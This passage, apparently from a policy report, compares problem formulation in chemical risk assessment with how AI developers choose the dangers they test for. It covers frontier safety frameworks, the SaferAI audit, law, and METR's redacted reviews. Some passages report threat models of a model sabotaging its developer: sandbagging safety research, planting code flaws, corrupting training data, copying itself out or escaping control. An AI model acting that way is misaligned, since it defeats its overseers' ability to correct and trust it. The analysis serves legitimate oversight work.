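Another test is to have several teams assess the same thing independently. In a European exercise on chemical plants in 1988–1990, 11 teams produced very different results, but *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the exercise was not detailed enough to explain why. The ASSURANCE project repeated the experiment from 1998 to 2001 with seven teams and a real ammonia storage plant. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline.

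The teams shared the same documents, visited the site once and saw the answers to one another's questions. Each then looked for hazards in its own way. Some used HAZOP or similar methods, some worked backwards from an accident to its causes, and some divided the plant into areas and went through a checklist for each. Most combined several methods.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that all seven teams in the project identified the most important hazardous events, although their scenarios differed substantially in detail. This suggests that competent analysts seldom miss the worst accidents at a familiar type of plant. But the finding covers only accidents that could harm people outside the site, and the project did not examine human and managerial factors in detail. Lauridsen and colleagues caution against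 extending the finding to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and ways to prevent them.

The teams' own reports remain unpublished, partly because they refer to confidential documents, so nobody outside the project can count how many hazards each method found.

The teams agreed much less about the size of the risk.

| Estimate | Lowest | Highest |
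|---|---|---|
| Yearly frequency of a truck's unloading arm breaking or coming loose | 0.15 in a million | 2,100 in a million |
| Distance at which ammonia from a ruptured pressurised tank could kill 1% of people | 570 metres | 3,800 metres |
| People affected by an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year (invented population) | 20 | 2,000 |

The highest estimate for the unloading arm was 14,000 times the lowest, even though the organisers told every team to assume ten deliveries a year. Much of the gap came from a difference in scope. One team divided the event into four causes: a broken arm, a truck that moved by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. It could find standard failure data only for the broken arm, so it estimated the other three by judgement, and those three made up most of its total. Without this team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times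 the lowest.

Lauridsen and colleagues called the team's estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and they may well be right. But the lower estimates are not good evidence that trucks rarely drive off with the arm attached. Teams that use the same kind of data can agree closely because they leave out the same causes.

Teams can list the same hazard and still assess different accidents. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the whole contents would escape at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof. Their estimates of the lethal distance ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of scenarios as the most important source of uncertainty in the final results.

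Differences in method could also affect what teams screened out. The six teams that estimated probabilities all ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely of the common scenarios. The seventh team counted the independent faults an accident would need and ranked the same rupture among the most likely. A team that dropped its least likely scenarios might have excluded an accident near the top of another team's list. The teams reduced this danger by keeping the most severe accidents even when they seemed very unlikely.

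A single team would probably have underestimated how uncertain its results were. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise in which individual teams' error ranges were much narrower than the spread between the teams' results.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Independent lists can also give a rough estimate of how much is still missing. Ecologists have long used a similar method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the whole population they marked.

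Suppose Anna and Ben search separately for the pathways by which a chemical could leave a factory. Anna finds 20 and Ben finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Ben has found half of Anna's pathways. If he also found half of all the pathways, his 15 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different pathways, so they have probably missed about five.

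This works only if Ben is as likely to find a pathway that Anna missed as one that she found. In practice some pathways are obvious to almost everyone and others to almost no one. Suppose a factory really has 40 pathways. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of the 20 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 obscure ones. On average, the result would be:

| | Pathways | Found by each reviewer | Found by both |
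|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Obscure | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 16.4 |

estimated total = (20 × 20) ÷ 16.4 ≈ 24.4

The reviewers find 23.6 different pathways between them on average, so they would conclude that they had missed about one, when they had actually missed more than 16. Neither copied the other, but both tended to find the same pathways, and the large overlap made their search look almost complete. If neither reviewer could find the obscure pathways, those pathways would not affect the estimate.

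The estimate can also be too high. If Anna concentrates on pipes and Ben on chimneys, their lists will overlap very little. Someone also has to decide when two descriptions refer to the same pathway, which can be difficult, as the ASSURANCE teams' various descriptions of ruptured tanks show.

Capture-recapture is better at showing that a scope is incomplete than at confirming that it is complete. If two reviewers each search the whole factory and their lists have little in common, they have probably missed a lot. If their lists are nearly identical, they may have been thorough, or they may have missed the same things because they had the same training. A toxicologist and a maintenance worker would therefore make a better pair than two toxicologists.

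### Reviewing the scope before analysis begins

Reviewers usually see an assessment when it is nearly finished, and by then adding a pathway may mean new measurements and a missed deadline. The scope is much easier to change before the analysis begins. At that stage, reviewers need to see the conceptual model, the decision it will support, and which pathways were excluded and why. It probably helps if they list pathways themselves before looking at the assessors' diagram, since the fault-tree experiments showed that people tend to overlook what a diagram omits.

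Reviewers can also compare a problem formulation with a set of questions it ought to answer. In *A problem formulation framework for the application of in silico toxicology methods*, Achar, Cronin and colleagues (2024) did this for computer models that predict whether a chemical is toxic. They took three basic questions from the general literature on risk assessment: what must happen for harm to occur, how likely is the harm, and is there a reasonable pathway to it? They examined 13 papers that described problem formulation for such models and found that the papers did not address these questions.

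An outsider can carry out this simple test from a published document. The result is not a strong criticism of a paper about a prediction method, because such a paper does not have to be a full risk assessment. But a regulator who uses the prediction still needs answers to the three questions, and Achar and colleagues argue that a missing component can leave it unclear what a model's results apply to.

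Public comment can add local knowledge, and companies may know about uses of a chemical that no database records. Outsiders can also force officials to examine a hazard they would rather ignore. In a 1988 draft report, Jerry Szymanski, a geologist at the Department of Energy, suggested that earthquakes had once driven groundwater hundreds of metres up into Yucca Mountain. If it happened again, the water could flood the repository. Nevada's governor released the report, and the *New York Times* ran a long article about it.

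According to Rechard and colleagues, several groups of scientists then tested the idea by studying the minerals in the rock and modelling how far earthquakes could raise the groundwater. The worst case was a rise of less than 20 metres. In 1992 a 17-member National Academy of Sciences panel unanimously found no evidence for Szymanski's claim. Nevada was not satisfied and kept funding studies of the idea until 2006. The episode took a good deal of time, but it gave the project much better grounds for dismissing this pathway.

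The number of public comments is a poor guide to what they add, since nearly all of them may be copies of form letters, as they were for EPA's 2024 chemicals rule. People with time, money or an organisation behind them are also more likely to comment, so the assessors may have missed a community's exposures even if nobody from it commented.

Assessors can ignore good advice, as EPA did when reviewers pointed out that drinking water was missing from its first evaluation of 1,4-dioxane. A review is more likely to change the scope if assessors have to answer each proposed addition in writing, as the Yucca Mountain analysts did when they screened the eight entries from the regulator's reviews.

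### Surveillance after approval

Surveillance means watching for harm once a product is in use or a plant is running. It is a check on all the other methods because it can reveal a harm that nobody predicted. In the spring of 2008, for example, beekeepers in Germany noticed that their bees were dying, which required no conceptual model.

Surveillance can reveal harms that the scope left out only if somebody is collecting the data, however. Nobody was regularly counting India's vultures, and it took about ten years to discover that diclofenac was killing them. A regulator that monitors only the harms it assessed before approval is also unlikely to discover the ones it left out. It has a better chance if it tracks general outcomes as well, such as deaths from any cause, and lets people report anything unusual.

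Rare harms need a large number of observations. Suppose *n* people use a product and none of them suffers a particular harm. The highest risk *p* that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If 3,000 people have used a product safely, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. With 300,000 users, this upper limit falls to 1 in 100,000, but only if somebody notices and reports every case. If people report one case in ten, the limit is ten times higher. A modest increase in a common illness is harder still to detect, because most of the patients would have become ill anyway.

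The biggest drawback of surveillance is that it detects harm only after the harm has begun. That may be acceptable for a skin rash that clears up when people stop using a cream, but it is a poor safeguard against extinction or a large explosion. Waiting to see whether a waste repository leaks over 10,000 years is also impractical.

### What each method catches and misses

The available measurements of how well these methods work all treat the hazards that people eventually found as the full set, so a percentage based on any of them would probably overstate how well the method works. In ASSURANCE the standard was the seven teams' own findings, and in the Google pilot it was past incidents. At Yucca Mountain it would be the enlarged list. The analysts began with 1,553 entries and added 103, which would make their starting list 94% complete. That figure leaves out any hazard that nobody listed,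 and the lists from different programmes presumably contained many duplicates.

It is easier to judge what sort of omission each method is likely to find.

| Method | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Generic lists | Known harms that assessors forgot or hoped to avoid | New harms, and details of a particular site |
| HAZOP | Departures from the design in a particular part of a plant | Harm from normal operation, and interactions between distant parts |
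| STPA | Bad instructions, poor timing and confusion about who is responsible | Losses and controllers that the team did not name at the start |
| Independent teams | One team's oversights and hidden assumptions | Anything outside their shared training, data or instructions |
| Capture-recapture | Signs that a search is far from finished | Hazards that are obscure to every reviewer |
| Early review and public comment | Local knowledge, unusual uses and weak reasons for exclusion | Harms to people who don't take part, and harms nobody suspects |
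| Surveillance | Harms that nobody predicted | Harms that are rare, delayed or unmonitored, until it may be too late |

Koessler and Schuett (2023) review methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, and advise against relying on a single technique. The table suggests choosing methods with different weaknesses. A second generic list will often have the same gaps as the first, especially if both draw on the same sources. An assessor with a small budget would probably learn more by going through one list and then asking someone who works at the site what it leaves out.

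## How the dangers to be tested in AI models are chosen

AI developers also have to choose which harms to look for before they can measure anything. The largest companies test new models for a short list of dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Drawing up that list is a form of problem formulation, although the companies use other words for it.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. For example, testers might ask a model to find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure or to break into a practice computer network. A risk domain is a class of severe harm that a developer tracks, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could contribute to a stated harm, including who would cause it and what help they would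 need.

Developers publish their choices in documents often called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

### Matching the chemical and AI terms

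Suppose a company has trained a model that can provide a lot of information about virology, and the company worries that a small group could use it to start an epidemic. Most terms from chemical risk assessment have a counterpart in this case.

| Chemical term | Counterpart in the example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model's ability to help someone make and spread a virus |
| Assessment endpoint | The survival of the people who could catch it (the "severe harm") |
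| Measure of effect | The model's score on a test about laboratory problems |
| Source | The trained model, which the company stores as a large file of numbers called weights |
| Exposure pathway | The course by which the model's help reaches the group |
| Risk hypothesis | The threat model |

A model's test score is at least as indirect a measure of the threat to people's survival as a test on laboratory birds is of the threat to a wild population. For example, a model can answer questions about laboratory work well and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

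The model's help could reach the group by at least four pathways:

1. Public use: the group signs up for the chatbot and gets round its safeguards.
2. Stolen or released weights: the group runs the model on its own computers, where the company can't monitor it.
3. Later fine-tuning: someone trains the model further, which can strengthen a weak ability or undo its habit of refusing dangerous requests.
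4. Use inside the company before release: an employee misuses the model, or the model itself does something harmful while it has access to the company's systems.

Testing the finished chatbot with its safeguards on provides evidence about the first pathway but little about the second or third. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends protecting the weights of dangerous models because anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

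The comparison between chemical and AI risk assessment is imperfect because people planning an attack, unlike chemicals, might look for ways around the controls. If a company blocks dangerous requests to its chatbot, some attackers may turn to stolen model weights instead, so a pathway that assessors screened out as minor may become more important.

Developers also care less about the total risk of an epidemic than about how much the model adds to it, which they call uplift. Suppose 200 untrained groups might attempt an attack, and the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%. The expected number of extra successful attacks is:

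200 × (0.006 − 0.001) = 1

Now suppose 20 groups of trained biologists might also try, and the model raises their chance from 5% to 15%:

20 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 2

These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice of population matters as much for AI models as it does for chemicals. A company whose threat model covered only novices would miss two of the three extra attacks, even if it estimated the uplift to novices perfectly.

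### How developers choose

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
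4. Net new: people could not have brought about the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools available before frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A capability must meet all five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This makes the list short, because a danger that very clearly meets four of them is still left off.

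The fourth criterion resembles Turner and colleagues' question of whether an insect's genetic modification is responsible for the hazard. The fifth excludes slow harms that people could still reverse, such as a gradual loss of skills among workers who rely on AI. There is a good argument for excluding them, because a company can watch for slow harms after release and correct them, whereas surveillance is a poor safeguard against an epidemic. But this works only if somebody is watching, and small effects over long periods can be easy to overlook, as the short bee tests illustrate.

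Anthropic weighs several considerations instead of setting a series of hurdles. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, explains that the company looks for harms that are both large and likely, a clear role for AI in causing them, and scenarios that make sense in light of history. It also asks whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether early warning signs would be hard to get. The first consideration can be written as expected damage, the sum over possible harms of probability times size:

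expected damage = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …

Measured by expected deaths, a 1% chance of a million deaths (10,000 expected) outranks a 50% chance of a thousand (500). Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally.

The historical check helps exclude far-fetched scenarios, but it could also exclude a form of attack that has been rare only because few people had the skill to carry it out. Anthropic therefore makes an exception where there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the historical pattern.

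Google DeepMind starts from the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. For each path, it identifies the smallest set of capabilities the model would need and uses that set to define a "critical capability level". This resembles drawing a conceptual model in risk assessment, because the company identifies the pathway first and then chooses a test to fit it. But the procedure can miss harms that arise through paths not on the list.

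### Should a danger have to be measurable?

OpenAI's second criterion appears to conflict with EPA's ecological guidelines, in which the agency tells assessors to find a surrogate for an important endpoint they can't measure. Under OpenAI's rule, a danger without a good enough test does not become a tracked category, however severe the danger.

OpenAI's approach differs less from EPA's and EFSA's than it first appears. Its criterion includes tests that OpenAI could construct, so a danger isn't excluded just because no test exists yet. EPA also allows ease of measurement to be considered at a later stage, and EFSA allows it from the start. OpenAI has a second list, of research categories, for dangers that do not yet meet the criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents these categories as a way of staying ahead of emerging capabilities.

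Still, what readers learn depends on when assessors consider measurability. The final report should disclose any endpoint that assessors named but failed to measure, but it may not mention one they never adopted. A research category helps only if the company keeps publishing what it has and hasn't learned about it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names a danger that the company only partly tests. One threshold concerns AI that could automate or greatly accelerate research in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess". This narrows the test for convenience, but Anthropic discloses the choice beside the threshold and gives two other reasons. AI research probably suits current models' strengths, and faster progress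 there could lead to all the other threats. Readers can therefore tell that a model that passed was not tested on its ability to automate weapons research.

### The domains in force in late 2026

| Developer and version | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
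| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |

A "misaligned" model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI's version is the oldest, but in May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The number of domains is a poor guide to how much they cover. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds cover fewer kinds of weapon than Google DeepMind's single domain, but they separate two kinds of attacker. The first threshold concerns people with a basic technical education, and the second concerns well-resourced teams that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists.

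OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI tracked it in its first framework, in 2023, but removed it from the tracked categories in 2025. OpenAI said it would handle the risk in other ways, including rules for how its models behave and limits on their use in political campaigns. The same revision moved nuclear and radiological dangers to the research list. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It calls its threshold exploratory and acknowledges that research into severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

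Both positions are defensible. Manipulation is hard to measure and usually slow, so it fits OpenAI's criteria badly. But a company that waits for a good test may have little evidence when it needs it, and an exploratory threshold at least commits Google DeepMind to building a test. OpenAI's silence about persuasion is not a sign that its models are less persuasive than Google DeepMind's.

Anthropic has changed its list of dangers several times. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It had adopted that trigger while it learned more about the threats, and concluded that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards. That month it also added a threshold for AI research, because rapid progress might outpace its ability to evaluate new models. In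 2025 its thresholds referred to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but those in the 2026 policy mention only chemical and biological weapons.

Cyberattacks are the most disputed omission. Anthropic monitors how people use its models in attacks, but its policy has no cyber threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the exclusion odd. He understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks the company needs to deal with the risk in practice. OpenAI's framework does cover cyber capabilities, and in August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out the highest level, "critical", in an upcoming model called Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

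The companies disagree partly because they set different thresholds for severity. OpenAI's starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals for a month could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover harm that would be significant but not severe, adding "tracked capability levels" that began with weapons and misalignment. The same revision also combined misalignment and AI research into one domain. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but noted that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement.

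### Each developer's share of the risk

A developer can also reduce the risk it has to address by comparing itself with its rivals. Google DeepMind may consider whether another company's public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards. If such a model exists, releasing another probably adds little risk.

This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but it leads to the same problem as judging exposure pathways separately. If five companies each release a dangerous model and point to the other four, each can call its own contribution small, and nobody has assessed the five together. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry. Anthropic's risk reports therefore discuss both the risk its own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

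### Use inside the company

Exposure to a new AI model begins before its release, although people outside the company tend to think it begins at release. Developers first use new models internally, often to write code for the systems that will train the next ones. Inside the company, a model may have more access and fewer restrictions than the public version.

For Anthropic, this is the main pathway for one of its threats, sabotage by the model itself. The February report lists eight ways a model could do it. It might deliberately do poor work on safety research, for instance, or plant hidden flaws in code, corrupt the training data of later models, or copy itself to outside computers. Only two of the eight are specifically about other organisations, namely rival developers and governments. Anthropic treats sabotage as a priority because it could make other catastrophes more likely. If it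 raised the chance of a catastrophe by half, the added expected harm would be half the expected harm of that catastrophe:

1.5*ph* − *ph* = 0.5*ph*

Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover an internal model if that model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale research fully autonomously. The reports would not have to cover an internal model whose only new capability was knowledge of chemical weapons.

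Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction. It requires safeguards against misalignment for internal uses that could enable severe harm, such as building security systems, but safeguards against misuse only for external releases. It argues that background checks and access restrictions already address the risk of employees misusing a model. Existing controls are a common reason for excluding a pathway, but they justify the exclusion only to the extent that they work.

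In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. It argued that the threat from weapons depended on large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through the public chatbot than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The exclusion is reasonable if the danger comes from many novices who each have a small chance of success, but much less so if one capable thief is enough.

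OpenAI has also begun to give internal use more weight. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable. It cites the evidence about Astra and a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and describes work on stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. If a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, an evaluation just before release comes too late to inform decisions about exposure during internal development and testing.

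### The SaferAI audit

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

| | Median company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
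| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The right-hand column shows the score for an imaginary company that copied the strongest commitment on every point. Even that company would get less than half the marks for identifying risks, so the weakness isn't due to just a few careless firms.

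In risk identification, companies scored lowest on committing to look for dangers nobody has thought of yet, and most scored near zero. These companies named domains such as weapons and cyberattacks but described no process for discovering others. Google DeepMind says it considers a wide range of risks and continues to assess whether to add domains, but this is a stated intention rather than a procedure that an outsider could check.

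The audit has limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and another team might have scored the same text differently. Their ideal came from a 2025 paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the audit, so a low score partly measures disagreement with SaferAI. The standards borrowed from aviation are also demanding for a field this young. Since the audit, Anthropic has rewritten its policy and Google DeepMind has revised its own, so the scores are no longer a reliable guide to either company's policy.

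None of this does much to explain away the result on unknown risks. A company with a routine for finding such risks would have had little reason to leave it out of a document meant to reassure the public.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. The code requires signatories to identify risks in two ways:

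1. They must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. They must also compile a list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which of them are systemic.

They then develop scenarios for each systemic risk. Because of the first step, OpenAI has to consider manipulation under the European code, although it doesn't track persuasion under its own framework. The second step comes closest in the code to a search for missing harms, and it involves roughly what SaferAI found lacking in the frameworks.

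California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This severity threshold is far lower than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But the definition leaves out manipulation, and because it requires a single incident, it also excludes harm that accumulates over many small events.

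The California law clearly covers internal use. Large developers must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, and must regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state. The European code covers a model's whole life, including development, but the duties behind it generally depend on placing a model on the EU market, so a company's duties for a model it never sells are less clear.

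Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Developers have no duty to make broad commitments, and the fines don't make up for this because they give companies a reason to promise little.

Companies have responded by separating their legal and voluntary documents. Anthropic says its policy is not designed to cover every legal obligation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the California law and the European code. Readers may therefore need both sets of documents to see the full scope of a company's assessments.

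Lawmakers also have to decide which developers to cover. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering those that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Computing power is easy to measure, but Anthropic notes that training a dangerous model may take less of it over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

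### The case for few domains

Anthropic's main argument for a short list is that it would rather study a few risks closely than end up "spreading ourselves thin". To study closely whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, a company needs realistic tasks, enough time to draw out the model's full ability, and specialists who know which steps defeat most people. Few people know enough about both weapons and AI, and a test written in a hurry may miss a dangerous capability while appearing to rule it out.

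Anthropic's own record supports this. In 2024 it began running its full assessments every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Testing more domains would presumably have made both problems worse.

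Severity is another good reason to prioritize some dangers over others. If one danger could kill millions and another could cause serious but recoverable losses, scarce expert time is probably better spent on the first. Safeguards against the listed dangers may also protect against unlisted ones. For example, tight security for a model's weights protects against any attacker who would need to steal them, whatever harm they intend.

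These arguments justify studying only a few domains in depth, but not failing to look for others. A developer can examine four dangers thoroughly and still keep a longer list, with a sentence on why each of the others was left out of the testing. The arguments also don't show that the current four are the right ones. Expertise tends to build up around the domains a company already tracks, so a danger outside them may look unmeasurable mainly because nobody has tried to measure it.

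## How AI evaluations are narrowed in practice

In a framework, a developer lists the dangers it intends to test for, but the tests usually cover less. Outside evaluators have only the access and time the developer has agreed to, and they often use questions written for another purpose.

Much of the public evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that has long tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Its recent reports describe the terms it worked under, which show some of the limits on its work.

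### What developers ask outsiders to examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who share non-public information with outsiders typically do so under individually negotiated contracts, which the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Some of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR, and would gain from better terms, but the terms METR has disclosed support the paper's account.

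METR's publication list includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. Two dealt with sabotage by a model, two with automated research and one with misalignment. In each, METR was responding to an argument Anthropic had written. Such reviews can expose a weak argument. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public text. But a reviewer has less reason to ask about dangers the argument never mentions.

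Anthropic's August 2026 report also covers chemical and biological weapons, but METR's list contains no review of that part. This doesn't show that Anthropic kept METR away from it, since METR mostly studies what models can do on their own and a biosecurity group would be better placed to judge the weapons section. Still, someone who hears that METR reviewed the risk report could easily assume METR reviewed all of it.

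The misalignment section of the same report rests on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, which presumably means that the company hasn't missed any pathway that matters. The rest of the argument depends on this claim, but Anthropic spends about two pages on it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and the risk that these agents could escape their company's control. This added a pathway that tests of a public chatbot leave out, but the pilot study still covered only misalignment.

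### Who can publish

The right to publish also affects scope, because whoever holds it can withhold findings from readers. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section in its Risk Report, or to redact any part of it. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

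The terms were different for two documents that METR published on November 5: *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The second examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. Anthropic could redact non-public information from both documents, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

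| METR's work in 2026 | Evidence it used | Effect of redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section | Anthropic's internal report only | None |
| Review of the automated research section | The private report and other non-public data | METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
| Assessment of the speed-up | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
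| Pilot with four developers | Information about agents used inside the companies | None that was important, except where the report notes it |

Anthropic deserves some credit for leaving the October review intact, since it was critical. But a veto can bias the public record even if a company seldom uses it. An evaluator who expects a veto may soften a conclusion, and readers can't count the reviews a company blocked.

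Anthropic has since begun sorting its evaluators into three tiers, and the highest gives six METR researchers access close to an employee's. At the lowest tier, evaluators such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Caution is justified because a detailed report on biological weapons could help someone make one, but a right to remove dangerous details would address this risk without letting Anthropic block the conclusion.

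### What the public versions left out

Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Someone who read only the public version could have agreed that the risk was low but relied too heavily on the monitoring as a reason.

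The November assessment used much more evidence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

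The public risk report made the speed-up from AI sound smaller than the private version did, describing it as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

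The public wording mattered because it gave a fairly clear "no" where the private text expressed uncertainty. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter by itself. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would disclose commercially sensitive information and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable defence of hiding the causes, but a much weaker reason for leaving out how uncertain Anthropic was about the size of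 the speed-up, since that would hardly help a rival.

### What access and time allow an evaluator to conclude

The fullest account of evaluators' access is *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026). It distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time, each of which a developer can give or withhold.

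| What the evaluator gets | What it allows | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to send prompts and read answers | Finding some dangerous answers and some ways round the safeguards | Whether other prompts would have worked |
| Some view of the model's internal workings, and the ability to train it further | Better estimates of how often it gives a dangerous answer, and of its full ability | Behaviour that only a closer look inside would reveal |
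| Full access to its internal workings | Searching for abilities that prompts don't bring out | How people will use the model in practice |
| The developer's own test methods and results | Checking the developer's claims and spotting poor tests | Dangers that neither side tested for |
| One to three weeks | Finding obvious weaknesses with existing tests | Anything that needs a new test or a second attempt |
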